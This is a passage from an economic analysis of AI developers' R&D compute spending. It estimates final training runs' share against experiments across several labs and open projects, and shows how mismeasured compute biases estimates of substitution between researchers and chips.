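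Z.ai's figure has a similar problem. Denain and Wu give $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025, while Epoch AI's spending breakdown gives $183 million for the last six of those months. That would leave $33 million for the second half of 2024, so compute spending would have risen more than fivefold in the next half-year, but Z.ai's total R&D expense, including staff, rose by only about a fifth. The $216 million may be another calendar-year figure, or the two calculations may define R&D compute differently.

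If compute made up the same fraction of Z.ai's R&D expense in both half-years, Z.ai spent about $336 million on R&D compute over the twelve months. If final runs cost 12.3% of $216 million, they would account for 8% of that total. But as with MiniMax, the published percentage may already be based on the right total. Both corrections either leave the share of final runs unchanged or lower it, so neither weakens the finding that final runs are a minority of the spending.

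### Owned chips and the video model

Denain and Wu's figure for Z.ai's R&D compute spending covers only fees to outside computing providers. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but its prospectus does not report how much of that cost went to R&D. Their estimate for final training runs includes any work done on that equipment, because they calculate what each model would cost to train on rented chips, regardless of who owned the chips used. As a result, final runs look like a larger share of R&D compute than they were. If the owned and leased equipment added 20% to Z.ai's R&D compute, the share would fall from 12.3% to 10.3%. The correction is probably modest, because Z.ai relies mainly on outside services for its core training and research. MiniMax uses only cloud services for R&D, so its share needs no such correction.

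Excluding Hailuo's final runs nearly halves the share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final runs, to 12.2%. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Nobody outside MiniMax knows how much compute those experiments used. If Hailuo took a third of the company's R&D compute, roughly in line with its share of revenue, final runs would make up about 18% of R&D compute for the remaining models.

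### Do followers need fewer experiments?

The three shares are also relevant to an argument about how labs catch up. A lab at the frontier has to explore many approaches without knowing which will work at full scale. A lab that is behind can read the leaders' publications, hear rumours, study how their models behave, or train on text those models have written. Even knowing that something is possible helps a lab focus its efforts. Followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs.

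MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Denain and Wu connect this with Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to distil it, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Z.ai does not fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. One of its later models, GLM-5, often identifies itself as Claude, which could mean that Z.ai distilled Claude as well. But a model can also learn to do this from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu give GLM-5's behaviour little weight as evidence.

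Denain and Wu consider three data points too few to settle the matter. MiniMax's result is also fragile because its lead over Z.ai comes largely from Hailuo 02, whose cost is very uncertain. Errors in chip prices and utilisation may partly cancel in a comparison of MiniMax and Z.ai, since both worked under similar conditions. They cancel less in comparisons with OpenAI, whose total depends mostly on the size of one cluster in Arizona.

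OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax or Z.ai. MiniMax earns much of its revenue from video, while Z.ai sells mainly to institutions. A company that releases nearly everything it trains will also have a higher share of R&D compute in final runs than one that keeps models internal, even if both experiment equally.

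Data from more companies would help, but final runs' share of R&D compute would still be an awkward test of the catch-up argument. Imitation can also reduce the compute needed for final runs, since a follower may already know a working recipe. A follower that halves its compute for both experiments and final runs saves half its budget, but the share stays the same. Distillation distorts the share in the opposite direction. When a follower collects text from a competitor's model, the competitor's chips generate it, so the follower's R&D compute omits work that another lab would have done on its own chips.

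Following one lab over time would avoid some of these problems. The catch-up argument predicts that the share of the lab's compute spent on final runs will fall as the lab approaches the frontier and has fewer results to copy. An even more direct test would compare the total R&D compute two labs had used by the time each reached a given level of performance, because this would count savings on final runs as well as on experiments.

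### Later years

Denain and Wu hoped that share sales by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would allow more estimates. So far, the filings have improved estimates of the totals more than estimates of the split. For Anthropic, the best figure for R&D compute in 2025 is still the $4.1 billion from press reports. Final runs would have made up most of that only if they cost more than $2 billion, about five times as much as GPT-4.5's final run.

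OpenAI's 2025 accounts are more helpful. Zitron reports that the company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D that year, and thinks this was most likely the cost of training its models. If 2025 resembled 2024, most of that money went to experiments and other work outside the final runs. The payment alone exceeds the $9 billion OpenAI had projected for all its R&D compute, though some of it may not have been for compute.

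The share of OpenAI's R&D compute that went to final runs may well have fallen in 2025, because total R&D compute grew while GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Heavier use of reinforcement learning could have offset part of the fall by making each operation more expensive.

Z.ai's newer accounts, the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), show R&D expenses of 2.13 billion yuan, about $296 million at the exchange rate Denain and Wu used. That was a third more than a year earlier, while revenue grew fivefold. Repeating the calculation for 2026 would require knowing how much of that expense went to compute and having a cost for each model Z.ai has released since.

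## Checking the estimates against developers' own records

A few developers who publish their training methods in full also log how much compute their experiments used. These logs measure that compute directly, without subtracting other uses from a total, so they help check whether experiments use more compute than final training runs.

### The Allen Institute's first count

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged the development of the OLMo models separately from their final training. These models preceded Olmo 3 and had up to 13 billion parameters. The team recorded the power draw of one server's chips more than once a second throughout each run, then multiplied it by the number of servers.

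The team did 813 development runs, looking for stable training setups, good settings and good mixtures of data. Work on the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters accounted for 531 of these runs and 68% of the development energy. Development runs used 459 megawatt-hours in total and final runs used 913, so final runs took 67% of the energy, the opposite of the pattern at OpenAI.

Development used about half as much energy as final training, or about a third of the total. In their 2026 study of Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues misstate this result as development taking about half of total compute, which would put final runs at 50% instead of about two-thirds.

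The team counted thirteen models as final runs, but the institute never released six of them because it had trained them for internal experiments. Those six used 84 megawatt-hours. Their training counts as experiment compute under the sorting rule, which lowers the final runs' share to 60%.

Final runs account for 59% of the paper's GPU-hours, but the total probably omits a run, so the energy figures are the better basis for the share. The paper reports 1.65 million GPU-hours in all and 680,000 for development, which leaves 970,000 for final runs. Dividing the final runs' 913 megawatt-hours by those hours gives an average of 940 watts per chip, but an H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with the data centre's overhead. The team trained one early model on a different supercomputer, and excluding its 149 megawatt-hours lowers the average to a plausible 790 watts.

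### Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, final runs took 1.49 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 18%. Morrison and colleagues break the total down by stage:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 31.5% |
| Training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2,481,000 | 2.5% |
| Training on worked answers | 300,000 | 7.1% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 67,000 | 2.9% |
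| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 8.2% |
| All stages | 8,335,000 | 17.8% |

The paper attributes the growth in development to the extra stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Its numbers only partly support this. The 2025 count already included experiments for pretraining and for training on selected data, and final runs took just 21% of the GPU-hours in those two stages of Olmo 3. Most of the fall in final runs' share from around 60% therefore came from running many more experiments in stages that the institute already had.

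The 18% leaves out synthetic data. The institute generated it on AMD chips, whose hours are not comparable with H100 hours, but energy use can be compared across both. The paper's emissions figures imply that data generation used about 2,030 megawatt-hours, slightly more than the 1,950 for all the final runs. Excluding data generation, final runs used 19% of the energy. Their share falls to 16% if data generation counts as an experiment, and rises to 32% if it counts as part of the final runs. Experiments account for most of the energy in all three cases.

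The log also gives some evidence about the claim that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy, so an hour of experiments used only about 8% less energy than an hour of final training, which suggests the chips were nearly as active in both. But power is only a rough measure of useful arithmetic. Chips generating answers for reinforcement learning drew almost as much power as those in pretraining while doing less useful arithmetic. A log of runs would also miss the time chips spent waiting between runs.

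### SmolLM3 and Apertus

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* gives a similar breakdown for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that the company designed to run on phones and other small devices:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 |
| Trials for pretraining | 69,120 |
| Trials during training | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

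The main run took 63% of the total compute. Trials can use little compute compared with a run this long. The standard trial trained a 1-billion-parameter model on eight chips for a day and a half, which is about 290 GPU-hours, or a thousandth of the main run. The team ran more than 100 trials, some of which trained the full-size model on less text.

Some of the restart and debugging time arguably belongs to the final run, since the sorting rule includes crashed stretches of a run that led to a release. Moving all of it there would raise the final run's share to 74%. The breakdown covers only pretraining, which is a larger omission. Including post-training would lower the share, because development took more than 90% of the GPU-hours in every post-training stage of Olmo 3.

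A newer record comes from Switzerland, where universities and the national supercomputing centre build the open Apertus models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that logged production runs used about 2 million of the roughly 9 million GPU-hours allocated to the project, or 22%. The log omits post-training, so the true share of final runs is somewhat higher. The team also started from the finished Apertus 1.0 models, and the 2 million GPU-hours don't include those models' original training on 15 trillion tokens.

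The Apertus figure resembles a company estimate more than the other open records do. It starts from all the chip time the project had, so the remaining 78% includes idle time as well as trial runs.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost figure for an AI model, $5.576 million for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3, covers only the final training run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training, all priced at $2 per GPU-hour. The report says the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes.

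Many readers took the figure as the cost of developing the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. This comparison is fair only if the other models' costs also exclude research.

DeepSeek has not said how much the excluded work cost, so nobody can calculate the final run's share of the total from V3's report. The final run would have occupied all 2,048 chips in the cluster for about 57 days. Renting the chips for a year at the same price would have cost $36 million. If DeepSeek had used them only for V3 and the research behind it, the final run would have been 16% of that cost. The company may have had the cluster for less time, or used other chips as well.

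DeepSeek later published an even smaller number for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, described the model in *Nature* that September. The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has three items:

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
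| Creating data for training on worked answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The table leaves out the V3 base model, which cost 19 times as much as the table's total. It also omits the experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that led the team to try the method at full size, and it has no line for the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1's data. Adding V3 brings the total to $5.87 million, which still includes almost no spending on experiments.

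*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute's models, uses the DeepSeek V3 figure as an example of reducing a model's cost to a single number. It lists costs that such a number leaves out, including repeated runs to find good settings, tests of partly trained models and days lost to unstable machines. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, Olmo 3's final runs cost $3.0 million. Development brought the total to $16.7 million, not counting synthetic data.

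### Earlier records and a rule of thumb

One of the earliest detailed accounts covers BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers released in 2022. According to *BLOOM* (2022), final training produced about 37% of the project's emissions, and intermediate runs and evaluation produced the other 63%. The group also released smaller versions of the model, whose training would count as final runs under the sorting rule, so the comparable share for final training may be higher than 37%.

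BLOOM's emissions also depend heavily on what one includes, so a ratio is only meaningful if both sides include the same things. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) puts the final run at 24.7 tonnes when counting only the power that the chips used for the work itself, and at 50.5 tonnes when counting everything else too, such as manufacturing the equipment.

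Final training also used most of the energy in another older project, the Arabic model Noor. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2022) reports 10.7 megawatt-hours for early experiments and 41.6 for training four models, so final runs took 80% of that energy. The team expected experiments to cost more for larger models, because problems in larger models are more expensive to debug.

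In 2024, Cottier and colleagues turned the evidence then available into a multiplier, the total compute for developing a model divided by the compute of its final run. They had four cases:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much compute as the largest one. This gives a multiplier of at least 1.14, and the true value is almost certainly higher because it leaves out failures and other experiments.
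- The developers of OPT-175B, a Meta model, put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Meta's AI infrastructure as a whole spent about half as much on experiments as on training, which gives 1.5. "Training" there included some retraining and searches for good settings, so the multiplier for final runs alone would be higher.
- For BLOOM, the 63% spent outside the main run gives 2.7.

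Cottier and colleagues settled on a 90% range of 1.2 to 4 for the ratio of total development compute to final-run compute, with a median of 2.2. Dividing 1 by these figures gives final runs a 25% to 83% share of development compute, with a median of 45%.

Later results are above that range. Olmo 3's multiplier is 5.6, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies about 10. The earlier multiplier was a reasonable summary of models from 2020 to 2022, but it would now understate development costs at a lab that experiments as much as these two. It also describes the development of one model, while a company's R&D compute for a year covers all its researchers' work, including work on future models.

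### Why the ratios disagree

| Record | Unit | Final runs' share of R&D compute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | Energy | 80% | Counts early experiments only |
| OLMo, 2025 count | Energy | 67%, or 60% after moving unreleased models | Measures only the chips' power |
| SmolLM3 | GPU-hours | 63% | Leaves out post-training |
| Cottier and colleagues' multiplier | Compute | 45% (25–83%) | Rests on four older cases |
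| BLOOM | Emissions | 37% | May count released small models as development |
| Apertus 1.5 | GPU-hours | At least 22% | Leaves out post-training and the original base models |
| Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 18% | Leaves out synthetic data |
| OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax | Dollars | 10–23% | Found by subtraction |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | None | Unknown | No record of experiments |

Part of the spread comes from how much each team had to find out for itself. Hugging Face already had a working recipe from SmolLM2 and based its standard trial model on one of Meta's published designs. Other projects had already paid for the experiments behind those choices. But teams that borrow from earlier work still need to run experiments, as Epoch AI notes of MiniMax and Z.ai.

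The share of compute that goes to research also depends on the length of the final run, so two teams that run the same experiments can report quite different shares. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens, a great deal for such a small model, because long training makes a small model more capable without making it more expensive to run. The final run was therefore large compared with trials on 45 billion or 100 billion tokens.

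Open projects' records may also omit some experiments. A researcher's short test on a few spare chips may never be logged, and the cost of earlier projects is left out when a new model reuses their results. Both omissions make final runs look like a larger share of the total. Company estimates have the opposite error, because the remainder after subtraction includes idle chips, unreleased models and synthetic data as well as recorded experiments.

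Idle chips and other unrecorded uses would have to take up a lot of compute to explain the whole difference between Olmo 3 and OpenAI. If final runs made up 18% of OpenAI's recorded compute, as they did for Olmo 3, unrecorded uses would have to make up 46% of its R&D compute to bring the final runs' share of the total down to 9.6%. It seems more likely that OpenAI also ran more experiments for each final run, as one would expect of a lab trying ideas that nobody has published.

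Morrison and colleagues regard the company estimates as support for their result, since their 82% share for development falls within the 77% to 90% range that Denain and Wu found. The agreement shows that real, logged experiments can take up most of a developer's compute, so a large remainder in the company estimates need not be an accounting error. It is weaker evidence about any particular company, because OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about 300 times as much as Olmo 3's would at $2 an hour, and the two studies count idle time and synthetic data differently.

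An analyst who knows only the cost of a final run will get very different estimates of R&D compute depending on which ratio they use. For a $100 million run, the estimate is about $150 million using the ratio from the 2025 OLMo count, $220 million using the median multiplier from Cottier and colleagues, $560 million using Olmo 3's ratio, and $1 billion using OpenAI's.

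## How the wrong category changes estimates of what limits research

Outside analysts who study what limits AI research often have only a compute total that includes final training runs or customer serving as well as experiments. If that total is always twice the experiment compute, using it causes a level error, which makes compute look too important relative to researchers. If the total grows from twice the experiment compute to four times, using it also causes a trend error, which distorts the estimate of σ, the measure of how readily researchers and compute can replace each other.

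### Compute's share of spending

Economists often use an input's share of spending to measure its importance, and Cunningham and colleagues set out the reasoning. Suppose a lab spends $70 on compute and $30 on researchers, and spending $1 more to raise both by 1% would yield 1% more research. If the lab has divided its budget well, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whichever input it goes to, so a dollar spent on compute alone also buys 1% more research. Raising compute by 1% costs 70 cents, so it yields 0.7% more research.

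An input's elasticity is the percentage by which research output rises when that input rises by 1%. Under these assumptions, compute's elasticity equals its share of spending, which is 0.7. But if a lab misjudges how much an extra chip would add to its research, that share will be a misleading estimate of the elasticity.

The table gives three versions of compute's share, based on 2025 spending figures that Epoch AI took from the MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses. Staff cost $48 million at MiniMax and $72 million at Z.ai. The last row uses Denain and Wu's estimates that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

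| Compute counted | MiniMax, $ million | Share of compute plus staff | Z.ai, $ million | Share of compute plus staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 180 | 79% | 192 | 73% |
| R&D compute | 142 | 75% | 183 | 72% |
| Experiments only | 110 | 70% | 160 | 69% |

The cost estimates for final runs are uncertain and cover slightly different months from the spending figures. If the true costs were between half and double the estimates, the last row would range from 62% to 72% for MiniMax and from 66% to 70% for Z.ai.

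Compute costs more than staff in every row, whichever category is used, but the choice of category changes how the companies compare. When all compute is counted, MiniMax looks six percentage points more dependent on chips than Z.ai. The gap almost disappears when only experiments are counted, because most of it came from serving MiniMax's customers and from its video model.

The choice also changes the estimated benefit of hiring more researchers. At MiniMax, staff's share rises from 21% in the first row to 30% in the last. If these shares are the elasticities and stay constant as the lab hires, doubling the number of researchers with the same chips would raise research output by 16% using the first row and by 23% using the last.

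Other results hardly depend on the shares. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by spending. Because they assume that researchers and experiment compute have both tripled each year, the average is also a tripling, whatever the weights. If compute had tripled while the number of researchers stayed the same, effort would have grown 2.4-fold with MiniMax's first-row share and 2.2-fold with its last-row share.

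*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute's share of R&D spending, because the share should rise as AI systems take over work from people. It calls separating compute from labour costs "straightforward accounting", which is probably right for a company looking at its own books. But even a correct R&D figure includes final training runs, so the share would also rise in a year when a lab trained an unusually large model, even if research had not become more automated. An outsider who used total compute spending, which includes serving customers, would also mistake growth in customer demand for automation.

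### Anthropic's compute and staff

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 5.8 times as much on compute as on personnel. Suppose, for illustration, that half of that compute served customers. Excluding it would lower the ratio to 2.9 and raise staff's share of combined spending from 15% to 26%. Someone who treated these shares as elasticities would estimate the value of extra researchers to be nearly twice as high as with the company-wide figures.

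Half may be too high an estimate of the share of compute used for serving. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's filing that compute for paying customers was at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. If 27% also held in the third quarter, the ratio of other compute to staff would be 4.2. But Gan's limit excludes compute for free users, and the short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter may have raised its serving share.

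Correcting the compute figure but not the staff figure can make the estimate less accurate than correcting neither, because the two errors can cancel. If half of the personnel cost was for staff who do no research and half of the compute was for customers, the research ratio would still be 5.8. At MiniMax, if two thirds of staff costs were for research, compute's share would be 77% counting only experiments, close to the 79% calculated from company-wide totals.

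Staff costs can also change for reasons unrelated to research. Dina reports that Anthropic's personnel expense fell from $1.857 billion in the second quarter to $1.711 billion in the third because some option awards had fully vested. Compute spending rose sharply over the same period, so the ratio of compute spending to staff costs went from 3.0 to 5.8. Leaving out share-based pay would raise the third-quarter ratio to 16. An analyst should average several quarters and state which kinds of pay the staff costs include.

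Level errors matter most when a conclusion depends on a threshold. Gan asks whether extra compute for AI safety research should come from customers or from research that makes models more capable. In Gan's main model, customers lose less if the compute comes from capability research whenever that research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute. Anthropic used at least 62% of its compute for things other than serving paying customers in 2025, a lower bound just under the threshold, and at least 73% in early 2026. The 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research. If those took ten percentage points, capability research could be as low as 63% and the recommendation could change, as Gan acknowledges.

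### From a production function to a regression

Shares from a single year can't show whether researchers and compute replace each other. For that, an analyst has to observe how labs change their mix of inputs when prices change. Whitfill and Wu use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. The formula applies to every positive σ except 1, where Y = K^γ × L^(1 − γ) replaces it.

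One more unit of compute adds research in proportion to γK^(−1/σ), and one more researcher adds it in proportion to (1 − γ)L^(−1/σ). Let r be the price of a unit of compute and w a researcher's wage. The lab gets its research at the lowest cost when an extra dollar adds the same amount through either input:

γK^(−1/σ) ÷ r = (1 − γ)L^(−1/σ) ÷ w

Collecting the inputs on one side gives:

(K/L)^(1/σ) = [γ/(1 − γ)] × (w/r)

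Taking logarithms and multiplying by σ turns this into a straight line:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

The constant is σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)). If an analyst plots compute per researcher against the wage relative to the price of compute, both on logarithmic scales, the slope is σ. This method doesn't require a measure of research output, which is useful because there is no agreed way to count discoveries.

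The trouble is that K is hard to observe. Suppose the analyst has only a larger total, M, of which experiments make up the share θ. Then M = K/θ, and the line becomes:

ln(M/L) = constant − ln θ + σ ln(w/r)

If θ is the same every year, −ln θ becomes part of the constant and the slope is still the true σ, so θ doesn't affect the estimate of whether researchers can replace compute. But a θ below 1 makes the constant too high, which makes the estimated weight of compute, γ, too high as well. If experiments always take half of a lab's compute, for example, the constant is too high by 0.69. With a σ of 0.7 and a true γ of 0.5, the analyst would then get a γ of 0.73.

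### When the experiment share changes

If θ changes over the period, a regression on the observed total gives:

measured σ = σ − cov(ln θ, ln(w/r)) ÷ var(ln(w/r))

The variance, var, measures how much the relative price moves. The covariance, cov, measures how much θ and the relative price move together, and it is negative when θ tends to fall as the relative price rises. Subtracting a negative covariance makes the measured σ too high.

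A hypothetical lab has a true σ of 0.7. Over several years, wages rise and chips get cheaper per unit of computing, so the relative price w/r rises tenfold. Customer serving grows quickly, and the experiment share falls from 60% to 30%. The table sets experiment compute per researcher to 1 at the start.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative price, w/r | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| Experiment compute per researcher, K/L | 1 | 5.0 | 5-fold |
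| Experiment share, θ | 60% | 30% | Halves |
| Observed compute per researcher, M/L | 1.7 | 16.7 | 10-fold |

Experiment compute per researcher rises fivefold, because 10^0.7 is about 5. The experiment share of total compute halves, so observed total compute per researcher (M/L) rises twice as much, or tenfold. Price also rises tenfold, so the measured σ is 1.0.

The same error appears in spending. When σ is 1, a lab keeps the ratio of compute spending to wages constant as prices change, because it buys proportionally more of whatever gets cheaper. In this example, total compute spending per dollar of wages stays constant, but spending on experiments per dollar of wages falls by half, because researchers can't make good use of chips as fast as the chips get cheaper. Growth in spending on serving exactly offsets that fall, so researchers and experiment compute look like ordinary substitutes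 even though a shortage of either limits how useful the other is.

Forecasts about automated research depend heavily on whether σ is 0.7 or 1.0. Suppose AI systems multiply research labour 1,000-fold while experiment compute stays fixed, and compute starts at 70% of research spending. With σ at 1.0, research effort rises 7.9-fold and would keep rising with more labour. With σ at 0.7, it rises only 2.2-fold and can never exceed 2.3 times its starting value. A level error also changes this ceiling. If compute's share were set at 79%, as in MiniMax's first row, the ceiling would be 1.7 times the starting value.

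The example uses 0.7, but the true value for AI research could be very different. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports that Oberfield and Raval estimated a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labour in the United States, but cautions that their estimate concerns traditional capital.

A rising experiment share causes the opposite error. If θ doubles while the relative price rises tenfold, a true σ of 0.7 appears as 0.4. A true σ of 1.2 appears as 0.9, so the analyst would conclude that a chip shortage puts a ceiling on research when researchers could work around it. The experiment share might rise at a lab that puts most of its new chips into experiments, or at one that pays for a very large final run at the start of the period and only small ones later.

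How large the error is also depends on how much prices moved:

| Change in θ | w/r doubles | w/r rises 10-fold | w/r rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | +1.00 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Falls by a quarter | +0.42 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Stays the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubles | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

Estimates over short periods are therefore especially risky. R&D's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell by about a quarter in one year. If the relative price doubled over the same year, the fall in share alone would add about 0.4 to the measured σ.

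### Why the share moves with prices

Changes in θ are likely to be related to changes in the relative price. If they were unrelated, the error would vanish. The price of chips per unit of computing has fallen during the same years that AI companies gained most of their customers. Any steady trend in θ will be correlated with a steady trend in prices, even if neither causes the other.

Labs can also change θ quickly. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. How it divides the pool depends partly on what customers will pay.

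Cheaper chips can lower the experiment share even without attracting new customers. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that the demand for tokens has a short-run price elasticity just above 1, so a 10% price cut increases usage by slightly more than 10%. Suppose the price of compute falls by 90%, token prices fall by the same proportion, and wages and the number of researchers stay the same. With an elasticity of 1, serving compute grows tenfold. With a σ of 0.7, experiment compute grows fivefold. If the lab initially split its compute equally between the two, its total compute grows 7.5-fold, and treating that total as experiment compute gives a σ of 0.88 instead of 0.7.

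For small price changes, the measured value is a weighted average:

measured σ = θσ + (1 − θ)ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the price elasticity of customers' demand. The smaller the share of compute used for experiments, the more a regression on total compute measures how customers respond to cheaper tokens. If ε is close to 1, customer demand will pull estimates towards 1 from above or below, making it harder to tell whether compute limits research.

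### The same problem with researchers

Headcounts have a similar problem, because companies usually report all employees. Let N be the observed headcount and φ (phi) the share of it who are researchers, so that L = φN. Then:

ln(M/N) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + ln φ − ln θ

Only changes in the ratio of φ to θ affect the slope. A lab that gains customers needs more serving chips and more salespeople and support staff. If both shares fall by half, the two errors cancel, and the measured σ is correct. But if the analyst replaces total compute with accurate figures for experimental compute and keeps total headcount, the staff error remains. If the relative price rises tenfold while the shares halve, a true σ of 0.7 would appear as 0.4.

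Whole-company totals for both inputs may therefore give a better estimate of σ than a careful compute figure combined with a crude headcount. But this depends on research's shares of compute and headcount happening to change at the same rate, which nothing guarantees.

AI agents that do research add errors to the measures of both compute (K) and labour (L). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models compute as a source of AI labour and leaves out compute for experiments, which it says could be a strong complement to research labour. Including both kinds of compute in K would combine an input that may replace researchers with one that may complement them. Headcount also understates labour when agents do research. If agents did no research at the start of a tenfold rise in the relative price and as much as people by the end, a regression that left them out of L would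 overestimate σ by 0.3. That figure ignores any effect of agents on the price of labour, which the human wage would no longer represent.

### Fixed effects and random error

Analysts with data on several companies often add company fixed effects to the regression. These give each company its own constant, which removes the effect of anything about the company that doesn't change over time. They correct for the difference if MiniMax always puts 60% of its compute into experiments and Z.ai always puts 85%, but not for a share that falls as a company gains customers.

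A year fixed effect gives each year its own constant, so it removes any change that affects all companies in the same proportion. If every lab's experiment share fell by 20% in 2025, the year effect would remove that fall.

The labs' shares seem not to have moved together, though. R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell, while Gan's minimum for the share of Anthropic's compute not used to serve paying customers rose. These figures are weak evidence of opposite trends because they cover different periods and a minimum can rise when the true share doesn't. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* does show that Anthropic's total compute spending grew faster, increasing fourfold a year compared with threefold for OpenAI.

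Year effects also remove most of the useful information about prices. Labs rent or buy chips in much the same market, so the price of compute falls for all of them at once. After the regression removes this common fall, only small differences between companies remain, and small differences in θ can then cause a large error. Suppose σ is 0.7 and an analyst observes two labs at the start and end of a period:

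| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative price, w/r | Rises 3-fold | Rises 2.5-fold |
| Experiment share, θ | Falls by 20% | Falls by 10% |
| Observed compute per researcher, M/L | Rises 2.70-fold | Rises 2.11-fold |

With company effects alone, the measured σ is 0.87. Adding year effects raises it to 1.35, because the regression now uses only the difference between the two labs. Lab A's relative price rose 20% more than Lab B's, while its observed compute per researcher rose 28% more. Nearly half of that 28% came from the change in experiment shares. An analyst should report results with and without year effects and not assume that adding them makes an estimate safer.

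Random error in θ does less harm if it is unrelated to prices, because it scatters the points around the line without tilting it. With ten yearly observations spread over a tenfold rise in the relative price, a typical error of 25% in θ gives the estimate of σ a standard error of about 0.11. If the true value were 0.7, the estimate would usually fall between 0.5 and 0.9, even with no other source of error.

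Random errors do cause a bias if the analyst reverses the regression and uses compute per researcher to explain prices. The slope should then be 1/σ, but random error in the explanatory variable flattens it. With the same ten observations and the same 25% error, a true σ of 0.7 would appear as about 0.87. Errors in K also cause a bias if the analyst calculates the price of compute by dividing spending on experiments by the estimate of K. An overestimate then makes compute look both cheaper and more plentiful than it was, which pulls the estimate of σ towards 1.

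### Reporting a range for σ

Since nobody outside the labs can observe θ directly, an analyst should not report a single σ as if θ had been constant. A range over plausible histories of θ takes only a few more steps:

1. Estimate σ from the observed total, keeping θ constant.
2. Set the lowest and highest experiment share that the evidence allows for each year.
3. Choose several paths within those limits, including the steepest fall and the steepest rise that they allow.
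4. For each path, multiply M by θ to get K, and run the regression again.
5. Report the lowest and highest σ, with the statistical error of each.

Experiments and other work outside final training runs took between 61% and 71% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, depending on how many years the company spread its research costs over. If R&D took 50% to 55% of compute spending in 2025, and final runs took 5% to 20% of that R&D spending, their share fell to between 40% and 52%. The relative decline would be between 14% and 44%, a wide range that still leaves out the uncertainty about synthetic data and idle chips.

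If such a fall had accompanied a tenfold rise in the relative price, a measured σ of 1.0 would correspond to a true value between 0.75 and 0.94. If the relative price had risen by only 50%, the corrected values would range from −0.4 to 0.6. A negative σ is impossible in this model, so a single year of such data could not distinguish strong bottlenecks from moderate ones.

The error in σ depends on when θ changes as well as by how much. In an example with five yearly observations, the relative price rises tenfold in equal proportional steps and θ halves. The error is 0.30 if θ falls steadily, 0.24 if it falls only in the last year, and 0.36 if it falls only between the second and third years. A dip in the middle year that reverses the next year causes no error. Trying only smooth paths would therefore make the range too narrow.

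A better compute total also narrows the range. Experiments' share of R&D compute varies little across the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, compared with how much R&D's share of total compute can change in a few years. If a lab's experiment share fell from OpenAI's 90% to MiniMax's 77% while the relative price rose tenfold, the error in σ would be only 0.07. For estimating σ, separating serving from R&D is therefore usually worth more effort than refining the estimate of final runs. The exception is a lab that trains one very large model in a year and none in the next.

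Readers who only want to know whether σ is above or below 1 can use a break-even value. With two observations, a measured σ corresponds to a true σ of exactly 1 when:

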